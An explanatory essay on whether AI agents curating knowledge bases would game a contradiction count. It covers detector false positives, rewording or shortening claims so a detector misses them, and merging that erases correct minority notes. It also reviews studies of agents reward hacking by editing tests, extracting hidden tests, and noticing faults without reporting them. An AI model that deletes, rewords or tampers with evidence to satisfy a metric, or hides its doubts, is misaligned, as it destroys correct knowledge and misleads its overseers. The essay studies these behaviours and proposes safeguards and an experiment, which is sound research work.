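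Precision was even lower on real documents. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could find contradictions within each of ten app privacy policies. Only 18 of the 120 contradictions the models reported were real, though the researchers counted borderline cases as false. One false positive came from WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for EU users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions.

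The flags also depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Only 3 of the 18 real contradictions were flagged under more than one combination of model and prompt. GPT-5.2 flagged 44 contradictions with a short prompt and 19 with a detailed one that defined "contradiction", so changing the prompt can cut a contradiction count by more than half without anyone editing a document. The detailed prompt was more precise, at 26.3% against 9.1%.

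*Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on contradictions in research papers, found that changing the model alone improved detection considerably. Better models should make fewer errors, but when contradictions are rare, wrong flags can still outnumber right ones. In the knowledge base of 10,000 facts, a detector that caught 95% of the contradicted facts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce about 314 right flags and 484 wrong ones.

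Subtle mismatches are also hard to detect. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice legal citations that do not support the text. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case, but when a citation pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest examples in court opinions. Models that caught more errors also raised more false alarms. The models often treated a shared topic as sufficient support. Two versions of a policy, or guides to two models of pump, share a topic in much the same way.

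### Clearing every flag

With the assumed rates of 70% and 30%, an agent that deletes every flagged fact removes 2,901 consistent facts, nearly a third of the knowledge base. It also removes 231 contradicted facts, but many of these may be true. A flag shows that two statements disagree, not which one is wrong, so the correct date for the Duke of Châtellerault's title also counts as contradicted. Up to 99 contradicted facts remain because the detector missed them, but the agent can still report zero detected contradictions.

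A careful agent that corrects only the real contradictions improves its score much less. Even if it fixes all 231 facts, the number of flags falls only from 3,132 to 2,901. The remaining flags are all false, so the agent can improve its score further only by changing sound text. The incentive to do this grows as the knowledge base gets cleaner. If a firm sets a target of zero flags, almost all of the last edits will be harmful unless somebody can dismiss false flags. If the agent can dismiss flags, it can reach the target without fixing anything.

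### Silencing a detector by rewording

An agent can also reword two contradictory claims until the detector no longer connects them. Unlike logical weakening, which replaces a claim with a weaker one, this method can leave both claims intact.

*A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes a detector that is vulnerable to this. González and Díaz work for Mentomy AI, whose software answers questions from document collections. A language model first turns each fact into an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Spain, capital, Madrid". The detector reports a conflict if two documents give different values for the same entity and relation, and the consistency score is the share of entity–relation pairs without a conflict. Names must match exactly apart from capital letters and accents, so González and Díaz acknowledge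 that the detector can miss a conflict if one document refers to "Spain" and another to "Kingdom of Spain".

In the pump firm, the runbook would give "pump, restart temperature, 80 °C" and the engineer's note "pump, restart temperature, 60 °C". If an agent changed the note to give a "recommended temperature for restarting", the detector might treat this as a different relation. The conflict would disappear from the count although both temperatures remained, and the additional entity–relation pair would also raise the score slightly. Standardising words can be useful editing, since the same detector would report a conflict between "21 January 1793" and "21 Jan 1793", but the score rewards both kinds of change equally.

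González and Díaz also damaged five sound documents by cutting text, inserting irrelevant material and making the terminology inconsistent, among other changes. They added no contradictions, and the detector found none, so the damaged collection kept a perfect consistency score of 1.00. A separate rating of document quality fell from 0.82 to 0.23. That rating would help an organisation notice such damage, but it does not measure truth. A collection with planted false values received 0.81, almost the same as the original.

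Other detectors can miss a claim because of its format. To save time, Mantravadi and colleagues excluded bullet points and sentences of fewer than ten words before comparing documents, so "Restart the pump at 60 °C" would never reach their judge. An agent could hide a contradiction from such a detector by shortening a sentence or turning it into a bullet point, and a reader might welcome the edit.

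A language model is less likely to be misled by a synonym, but vague wording can still make a contradiction hard to judge. Semnani and colleagues found it unclear when "a few years" contradicts a specific number, and had to give annotators rules for such cases. Mantravadi and colleagues avoided the difficulty by telling the model that wrote their contradictions not to use words such as "may", "sometimes" and "certain". Their results therefore give little indication of how well detectors handle hedged contradictions.

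A sensible rule for avoiding false alarms can still reward vagueness. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) distinguishes direct conflicts from differences in detail. For example, two sources are compatible if one dates a film to 1981 and the other to 30 March 1981. But if an agent changes the runbook's "80 °C" to "a suitable temperature", a detector that follows this rule would classify the disagreement with the engineer's note as a difference in detail. The engineer and the runbook's author still disagree, but a technician can no longer tell this from the two documents.

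## What merging does to minority positions

An agent that merges conflicting documents has to choose which claims to keep. The consistency score doesn't help it choose, because the score doesn't measure whether a claim is true. The choice depends instead on the merging rule, or on which claims a language model happens to keep as it writes. Both often favour the claims that most documents repeat.

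### The value of a claim that is probably wrong

A firm can gain from keeping minority positions even if most of them are wrong. Suppose it has 100 disputes like the one between the pump firm's runbook and its engineer, each with a single note that contradicts the official text. Ten of the notes are right. Following a wrong instruction costs £5,000, and an inquiry that settles a dispute costs £200. If an agent deletes all the notes, nobody knows which instructions to check, so staff follow the official text and the firm loses £50,000 on the ten cases where that text is wrong. If the firm keeps the notes and looks into every dispute, it spends £20,000 and avoids those losses. At these prices, the inquiries save money if more than 4% of the notes are right (200/5,000).

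Hunter and Konieczny, in *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information*, similarly argue against removing every inconsistency. If a taxpayer claims six children on one form and none on another, the contradiction is useful evidence for a fraud investigation. A clerk who corrected one form to match the other would destroy that evidence. They also warn that resolving a conflict immediately can force an arbitrary choice and discard valuable information. For example, a team collecting software requirements may settle a disagreement before anyone has considered the options properly.

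Hunter and Konieczny add that having contradictory information about a fact is different from having none. A technician who reads only "80 °C" will use that temperature, but one who also reads that an engineer disputes it can ask first. They accept that some inconsistencies need resolving, and think that whether and how to resolve one should depend on the context. They support these claims with examples, not measurements.

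### March's model of organisational learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated what happens when members of an organisation quickly adopt its official beliefs. Reality in the model consists of 30 independent facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members has a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. The members' beliefs are random at first, and the organisation's official beliefs, called its "code", all start at 0.

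| Parameter | Meaning | Values in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Chance per period that a member who differs from the code on a fact adopts its value | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| p2 | How readily the code changes to match better-informed members | 0.5 in most runs |
| p3 | Chance per period that a newcomer replaces a member | 0 in the basic model |
| p4 | Chance per period that a fact reverses | 0 in the basic model |

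In each period, members learn from the code, and the code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With p2 = 0.5 and k = 3, the probability is 87.5%. Neither the members nor the code has direct contact with reality, so knowledge improves only through this copying.

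A high p1 removes disagreement quickly. As long as the code stays the same, a dissenting belief survives five periods with probability (1 − p1)^5. This probability is 59% for p1 = 0.1 and 0.001% for p1 = 0.9.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The members and the code always came to agree on every fact, though they were sometimes wrong. When members adopted the code more slowly, the final code matched more of reality, especially if the code changed quickly. Members gain at first by adopting the code, because it is more accurate than the average member. But the organisation can learn only from people who deviate from the code, so it stops improving once everyone has converged.

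A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform population with the same average p1. Before everyone agreed, the slow learners produced most of the gain but the fast learners received most of the benefit, so nobody has an obvious incentive to learn slowly. The pump firm's engineer is in a similar position, because colleagues would benefit from a dissenting note that only the engineer has reason to defend.

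March then introduced turnover. When p1 was high, moderate turnover improved the code, even though newcomers had random beliefs and knew less on average than the people they replaced. Long-serving members mostly repeated what the code already contained, while newcomers occasionally held correct beliefs that contradicted it.

Agreement did the most damage when reality changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each period and no members left, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of chance. When each member also had a 10% chance of leaving, accuracy stayed moderate.

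Official documents resemble March's code, and notes by individual staff resemble the members' beliefs. An agent that promptly edits the notes to match official policy would act like a high p1. But the comparison has limits. The simulation identifies the better-informed members by checking their beliefs against reality, which a company usually cannot do. The code also follows the majority within that group, so one engineer who is right about a pump has no effect if most well-informed colleagues disagree. March's results support keeping varied beliefs, but they don't guarantee that a particular correct claim will prevail.

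### Later versions of the model

Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from March's description and varied how much the members knew at the start. In the original, a third of the initial beliefs are right, a third wrong and a third neutral. When Chanda and colleagues made the initial beliefs much worse, faster adoption of the code produced more knowledge, reversing the original result. These organisations also learned less than half as much as better-informed ones. Slow convergence thus helps only if enough of the dissent is right, and an archive whose deviating notes are nearly all errors might do better to converge.

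Several other simulations suggest that partial separation is useful. According to the review by Chanda and colleagues, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) divided members into semi-isolated groups and got the best final results with moderate contact between the groups. Lazer and Friedman (2007) found that networks that spread information efficiently did better on complex problems in the short run but worse in the long run. Kane and Alavi (2007) added email, groupware and repositories of best practices to March's model, and each affected learning differently.

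Posen and Levinthal (2012) found less support for exploration. In their model, one decision-maker chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs, and rapid change eventually makes it better to rely more on what the decision-maker already knows.

All of these results come from simulations, which can contain mistakes that the published text doesn't reveal. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, revisit March's study and argue that even when a model's code is published, other researchers should also rebuild the model without looking at the code.

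### How the merging rule selects a claim

Logicians study a related problem called belief merging, in which several sources with conflicting beliefs have to produce one consistent set. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez distinguish majority operators, which favour what most sources support, from arbitration operators, which try not to leave any source too far from the result. A general formula covers simple versions of both. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, use it to merge film reviews:

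D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

Here ω is a candidate result, K₁ to Kₙ are the sources, and d is the distance between the candidate and one source. The function f combines the distances into one number, and the rule selects the candidate with the lowest number. If f adds the distances, the majority tends to win. If f takes the largest distance, the rule resembles arbitration.

Suppose three runbooks give a restart temperature of 80 °C and the engineer's note gives 60 °C. The distance is the difference in degrees.

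| Merged temperature | Distance from each runbook | Distance from the note | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 °C | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 |

Minimising the total distance gives 80 °C, and the engineer's claim disappears. Minimising the largest distance gives 70 °C, which no document recommends. Such a compromise can be reasonable for preferences. If three people want the office at 24 °C and one wants 18 °C, they might settle on 21 °C. But if 60 °C is the correct temperature for the pump, both rules give a wrong answer.

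The total distance also depends on how many copies of each document exist. With one runbook and one note, every temperature from 60 °C to 80 °C has a total distance of 20. A second copy of the runbook gives 80 °C the smallest total, although it adds no evidence. An agent that removes duplicates before merging can therefore get a different result from one that merges first.

Copies don't affect the largest distance, so minimising it protects a correct outlier, but it also protects an absurd one. If somebody had mistyped the temperature in the note as 600 °C, minimising the largest distance would give 340 °C, while minimising the total would still give 80 °C.

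The formula also allows constraints on the result. If the firm accepts only temperatures that appear in a document, minimising the largest distance produces a tie between 60 °C and 80 °C. The tie is more useful than 70 °C because it shows that the firm needs other evidence. Aghaebe and colleagues resolve ties by averaging the candidates. This works for film reviews, where "mixed" can fairly describe opinions of the acting, but for the pump it would give 70 °C again.

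### How language models treat minority opinions

An agent may also merge several documents without an explicit rule by asking a language model to combine them. Researchers have tested how this affects minority views, mainly with public opinions, political debates, reviews and news.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) includes a test with 1,000 written opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. The researchers asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who answered yes as a minority. Language models summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

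Every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The best and worst of the 18 models in the wider benchmark differed by about 0.05 to 0.1 on this measure, so a gap of 0.08 is substantial.

People can be mistaken about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used embeddings to find opinions that were unusual compared with similar ones. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When they chose the same proportion of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

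The two methods identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many self-identified minorities expressed uncertainty, for example by writing that more data was needed on the effects of tariffs, and their opinions were often close to mainstream ones. The summaries may therefore have neglected tentative statements as well as rare ones. A company could lose useful doubts in the same way, since an engineer who suspects an error in a runbook may well write cautiously. The exact gaps are uncertain because the judging model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48).

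A source can also disappear because of its place in the input. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Four of the five models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less accurately than those near the start or end. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 omitted many of the middle speakers, while GPT-5 showed little effect.

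The deliberation study found no meaningful effect of order. Neither did *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), which tested 13 models on news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The models under-represented centrist views, and mid-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones in the same family, so a firm can't assume that a larger model will preserve more viewpoints. Many of the models in these studies now have successors, which may behave differently.

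Common automatic checks can miss an omitted source. Cunningham and colleagues wrote a short debate among three speakers and scored summaries of it with BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning. A summary that left out one speaker scored 0.71, while a legitimate paraphrase that included all three scored 0.62. When they scored each speaker's contribution separately and averaged the results, the summary with the missing speaker scored 0.51 and the paraphrase scored 0.56.

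### Attempts to make summaries fairer

Asking a model to be fair had little reliable effect. In a study by Cunningham and colleagues, an instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found that the benefit of fairness prompts depended heavily on the model.

Dividing the task into steps worked better, although accuracy fell for the first speaker as it rose for those in the middle. In the most detailed method that Cunningham and colleagues tried, a model summarised each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal, combined the material under each heading, and then wrote the full summary. When Claude Sonnet 4 summarised a debate in one step, their regression implies an accuracy score of about 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.18 for one halfway through. With the extra steps, the implied scores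 were about 0.38 and 0.26.

Aghaebe and colleagues separated the choice of content from the writing. A model recorded whether each film critic was positive or negative about seven aspects of a film, such as the script and pacing. The merging rule combined these verdicts, and a language model wrote a summary from the result. For comparison, the researchers had models fuse the reviews directly. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the summaries from 1 to 10 on coverage and contrast. Coverage meant how well they included important and contested opinions, and contrast meant how explicitly they presented disagreements.

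| Model | Coverage, direct | Coverage, merged first | Contrast, direct | Contrast, merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |

Merging first greatly improved the summaries by the LLaMA models but made little difference to those by the Qwen models. BERTScore again barely reflected the improvement, rising only from 0.83 to 0.84 for LLaMA-3B. The researchers also read summaries of 50 films and found that minority views disappeared less often when merging came first.

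It is less clear how much the merging rule contributed. If it minimises a plain sum of distances and treats the aspects independently, it gives each aspect the majority's verdict, and a mixed one only when the critics are tied. It would then differ little from majority voting, though Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative. None of the methods they compared records the aspects without merging them, so the improvement may have come from giving a weak model a short, complete list to write from.

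Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained three small models to write fairer summaries of product reviews and tweets, each labelled by sentiment, ideology or stance. For each set of documents, a model wrote one summary of the full set and two more after the researchers had removed a tenth of the documents, once from the group that the first summary covered best and once from the group it covered worst. They then trained the model to prefer the fairest of the three summaries to the least fair, giving more weight to examples that corrected a bias across the whole collection.

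The bias across the collection fell by 62% to 73%, depending on the model, but the imbalance within individual summaries fell by only 12% to 21%. The second result matters more for a knowledge base, because if one merge removes a correct note, a different merge that favours the other side does not restore it.

Human readers judged the new method's summaries fairer in 18 of 30 pairs, and those from a simpler form of the same training fairer in 9. An automatic judge found that the new method left summary quality roughly unchanged, while prompting for fairness reduced it sharply in two of the three models. To use the method, a company would first need to label which side of a dispute each document supports.

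### Wrong and obsolete documents

Some minority documents are wrong or describe rules that no longer apply, so giving them equal space can badly mislead readers. Suppose the firm with 100 disputes displays each note beside the official text, holds no inquiries, and leaves technicians to choose at random. They will choose wrongly in about 50 cases, costing £250,000, five times the loss from deleting every note. Whether the firm should keep minority positions therefore depends on what it does with them.

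Researchers who measure fairness use different standards for how much space a view should get. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi measure both equal representation, in which every political side gets the same share of a summary, and proportional representation, in which each side's share matches its share of the sources. If nine documents recommend 80 °C for a pump and one recommends 60 °C, the 60 °C claim would get half the space under the first standard and a tenth under the second, regardless of who has tested the pump.

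A summary of a public consultation is supposed to report what people think, so leaving out a minority makes it less accurate, whether or not the minority is right. A maintenance guide should instead state what works, and the number of documents that support a technical claim is weak evidence that it is correct, particularly if some of them were copied from others. The experiments suggest that language models tend to neglect rare claims, but they don't establish whether models neglect correct claims more than wrong ones. Nobody rewarded the models for consistency, so the losses are better evidence of error than of metric gaming.

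A firm can often confirm from its own records that a document is obsolete, and then show most readers only the current one. Disputed claims need tests, and the firm may not be able to afford one for every disagreement, so it could start where errors are expensive and tests are cheap. The source's record may also help. Hunter and Konieczny suggest that a high level of contradiction can be a reason to distrust a source, but that the firm should weigh this against how much important, uncontested information the source provides. The firm would then have more reason to investigate a disputed claim early if it came from an engineer whose other notes have proved useful.

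## Experiments on agents that remove what a check inspects

No published study appears to have tested whether a curation agent deletes documents to clear flags, but researchers have tested similar behaviour in programming. Coding agents often have to pass automated tests. When a test fails, the agent can correct the code, or it can delete or alter the test. Tampering with the test is a form of reward hacking, the usual term for an AI system gaming a metric. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls it "test-oracle tampering", a term that covers changes to tests, expected outputs and anything else that determines whether code counts as correct.

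### Tests that only cheating can pass

Programmers sometimes delete a test for good reason, so a missing test doesn't prove that an agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by creating tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing collections and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong; for example, a test requires a function to return 5 when the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5, much as a knowledge base might contain two incompatible statements.

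Agents had instructions to put the specification first, to stop if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken its instructions. The agents could still read and edit the test files, and could submit several times, with feedback after each failure.

One collection had 103 short programming problems and the other had 349 repairs to real software projects. GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, cheated on 76% of the one-off project tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems.

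On the conflicting project tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. For example, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two incompatible tests both passed.

### Results from 2026

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine competition problems whose checkers were already faulty because they rejected some valid solutions or relied on wrong data. Each model attempted each problem five times, for a total of 360 runs. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent submitted a canned answer or changed the test files. This happened in 85 runs (23.6%), including 35 in which the agent changed the test files. On nine comparable problems with sound checkers, the rate was close to zero. The 23.6%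 rate overstates how often current models hack in general, because Gomez had screened out six other models that rarely did so.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied agents that build statistical models from tables of data. The agents tried to improve a visible score, and the researchers checked the results on data the agents had never seen. In one task, the visible test rows were near-copies of training rows, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. Across seven agents and three tasks, AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and 72.5% in the task with near-copies. In half the runs, the prompt asked only for a better score, so some agents were arguably following instructions. The agents deleted nothing, but their models did worse on the hidden data than the visible score suggested.

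Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
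|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Still, judging the model only by its passes would overestimate its time horizon at least 23-fold compared with METR's standard method. In the examples METR describes, the model extracted hidden tests and source code rather than deleting anything.

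The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes them as lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed cases. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise.

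According to *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, the model hacked impossible coding problems at rates of 37.5% and 20.0% in two conditions, the lowest rates among the models compared. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

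### What reduced cheating

Instructions helped, but by very different amounts:

| Change | Study and agents | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short problems | Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, project tasks | Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| One added line against cheating | Gomez, eight models | 23.6% | 16.9% |
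| Tool for reporting faults | Gomez, eight models | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | Gomez, eight models | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool together | Gomez, eight models | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Rule against invalid shortcuts | Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Giving agents an acceptable alternative to cheating often worked well, though the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on GPT-5. In Gomez's study, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely when they had both the policy and the reporting tool. Fifteen of the 19 remaining hacks involved tampering with tests, the behaviour closest to deleting a document, so the measures reduced tampering less than they reduced canned answers. The prompts that introduced the tool also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate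 the tool's effect from that of the advice.

Agents often noticed faults without reporting them. Across all of Gomez's test conditions, the agents' reasoning or code comments mentioned a problem with the tests in 44.3% of runs, but their final answers mentioned one in only 11.8%. An organisation that reads only a curation agent's closing summary could similarly miss the agent's doubts about a deletion.

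Limiting agents' access to the tests had clearer effects. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but also made agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped agents from editing them, although agents could still write code to fit a faulty test. A curation agent has to read documents and change some of them, so an organisation cannot fully apply either measure, but it can withhold permission to delete documents.

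The evidence on training is less direct. AISI found no consistent link between capability and cheating, and infers that training methods, including training for good behaviour, largely determine how often models cheat. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits this view, but the models differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training.

### Tests on data-cleaning, memory and knowledge-base agents

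No study appears to have rewarded a data-cleaning agent for passing a validation rule and then counted the valid records it dropped. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) comes closest. It compares seven configurations, most of them using a language model, on financial, clinical and environmental data, including versions with planted errors. The most cautious configuration made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but it made no direct repairs either. The rates of unsafe and unnecessary changes were already zero before Fadlallah added the policy of caution, so the policy doesn't explain them. Fadlallah didn't reward any of the agents for satisfying a rule, so the study doesn't test metric gaming.

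Researchers have trained memory agents that can delete entries, but have generally rewarded them for useful answers. The memory manager in *Memory-R1* (2025) can add, update or delete entries, and is rewarded when another model uses the resulting memory to answer questions correctly. In *AtomMem* (2026), deletions increased substantially during training on question answering, but disabling deletion had only a marginal effect on performance, probably because the tasks mostly involved accumulating facts that did not conflict. Deletion mattered more when the researchers capped the number of entries. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), lists the possible deletion of safety-critical information as an open concern.

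The closest test on a knowledge base is in *Training a Knowledge Base* (Pan and Yu, 2026). The agent worked on a collection of 5,864 one-sentence documents about fictional people. In each round it answered a question, saw the correct answer, and edited the collection to make similar questions easier. Over 200 rounds it made 307 calls to add a document, 12 to delete one and 3 to edit one. Most of the additions were index pages, such as a list of links to everyone living in a city.

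A separate agent, running on the same language model but unable to edit anything, then used the edited collection to answer unseen questions. Each question involved two keys, such as people or places. When training had covered both keys, the agent's score rose from 0.765 to 0.941 out of 1. When training had covered neither, the score fell from 0.794 to 0.765. These changes are imprecise because each group had only 34 questions.

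This shows that an agent that can delete documents may do so sparingly when its instructions favour useful answers. But the agent had few if any contradictions to remove, because a program had generated the documents from a single set of facts. It was also instructed to build indexes. Pan and Yu did not include an agent rewarded for consistency. They observe that people who maintain wikis with AI agents already have them check for contradictions and outdated claims, a practice that nobody has formally evaluated.

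### How far the coding results apply to documents

A curation agent can remove what a check inspects more easily than a coding agent can, because editing documents is its job, whereas a coding agent that edits a protected test breaks an explicit rule. Deleting a document takes one action and, as the earlier proofs show, never increases an inconsistency count.

Bad deletions may also be harder to recognise than altered tests. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to review records of cheating on project tasks, the models caught only 42% to 65% of cases. They sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as that the change kept the software compatible with older versions. A curation agent could similarly delete a correct note and say it was removing outdated guidance.

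One objection to the comparison is that a test suite gives an exact pass signal, while a contradiction detector is noisy. A coding agent can rerun the test after a change and see whether it worked. A detector might miss a real contradiction or flag a harmless new sentence, which makes it harder for an agent to learn which rewordings help. Noise gives less protection against deletion, because deleting a document removes every flag attached to it, right or wrong. False flags may even encourage gaming, since correcting facts cannot clear a flag on two documents that are both already correct. Gomez found cheating mainly in a similar situation, where the checker was faulty and an honest solution could fail.

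Many curation agents follow prompts and have never trained on a consistency score, but they may still game one. The researchers in these experiments did not train the agents on their tasks, and the agents still cheated when they could see a test or score to satisfy. Their earlier training may have contributed, because developers often train coding models with tests as the reward. If so, agents may be less likely to game a contradiction count than a coding test.

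The coding experiments also don't measure lost knowledge. In the impossible tasks, the altered test was wrong, so an agent that changed it back broke its instructions but corrected the test. Gomez found that agents still submitted a correct solution in 70 of the 95 runs where they changed test files. These results show that agents will alter evidence without permission, but not that they prefer to remove correct evidence.

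GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of one set of programming tasks and 76% of another, so neither rate predicts how often an agent would cheat when editing refund policies. The evidence justifies safeguards against deletion, but the size of the risk in a knowledge base is unknown.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same agent identical copies of one document set and vary only the reward. One run would reward the agent for reducing the number of detected contradictions. A second would reward it when a separate model answers questions correctly from the edited collection. In a third, the agent would tidy the documents without a score, which would show how much damage comes from ordinary mistakes.

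The documents should describe an invented firm, so that the answering model can't rely on what it already knows. The experimenters would also know the truth about every planted conflict:

| Planted material | Sound response | Damage to count |
|---|---|---|
| A correct note, a wrong runbook and a test report that settles the matter | Correct the runbook | Deletion of the note |
| Two conflicting claims and no evidence to settle them | Keep both and refer the dispute to a person | Loss of either claim |
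| A global policy and a different country policy | State where each applies | Loss of either rule |
| Similar guides to different pumps | Keep both | Wrong merge |
| True duplicates | Merge them | None, if the content survives |

The test should include true duplicates, because otherwise an agent that changes nothing would look ideal. Every agent also needs a way to refer disputes to a person. Without one, the unsettled conflicts would be impossible tasks, and the experiment would mainly repeat the coding results.

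The experimenters would count deletions, wrong merges and lost answers. A lost answer is one that the answering model gets right from the original documents but wrong from the edited ones. The loss rate is the number of lost answers divided by the number of answers the model got right from the original documents. Language models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so the experimenters should also run the model twice on the untouched collection and compare the results. For unsettled disputes, the correct answer is that the documents disagree, so an agent that deletes one side would lose that answer even if the remaining claim were true.

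Counting deletions and merges requires a record of where each piece of content went. Pan and Yu tracked the origin of every document, including those absorbed in merges, and hid this information from the agent. The same method would show whether a missing claim had moved to another document or disappeared.

The final questions must differ from those used for the reward, because an agent can also game a reward based on answers. In an earlier version of their experiment, Pan and Yu found that 80% of the documents their agent wrote simply stated the answer to a training question. *DeltaMem* (2026) objects to answer-based rewards on related grounds, because questions cannot always cover every entry in a memory. With an invented firm, the experimenters can write a final question for every planted fact, including those the reward questions don't cover.

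Two further comparisons would address the objections about detectors and training. The experimenters could run the consistency arm once with a perfect list of the planted conflicts and once with a real, error-prone detector. They could also compare an agent that only sees its score in the prompt with one trained to improve it.

Suppose the agent with no score deletes 10% of the correct minority notes and the agent rewarded for consistency deletes 20%. The experiment would need about 200 such notes in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. This calculation assumes the deletions are independent, but decisions within one collection can influence each other, so the notes should be spread over many collections.

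The prompted version could be inexpensive. Pan and Yu ran their 200 rounds on a small model in just under seven hours for about $13. Training agents on each reward would cost more, but researchers could run the prompted comparison first.

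## Evidence from organisations and from reported incidents

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but hospitals and customer-support teams have managed similar counts for years. Hospitals try to reduce duplicate patient records, and some support teams have set targets for how many articles their staff write. People do most of the editing there. AI agents were also reported in 2026 to have destroyed files, though these incidents have more to do with permissions than with metrics.

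### Duplicates and overlays in patient records

A hospital keeps an index that links each patient to a medical record number. If a clerk fails to find a returning patient and creates a new number, the result is a duplicate, which splits the patient's history across two files. Hospitals use the term overlay when one file contains two patients' information. The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), a professional body for health records managers, describes several causes of overlays in *Managing the Integrity of Patient Identity in Health Information Exchange* (2009, since updated). Staff may open the wrong patient's file when they book a visit, a connected computer system may send data to the wrong file, or somebody may merge the files of two different people.

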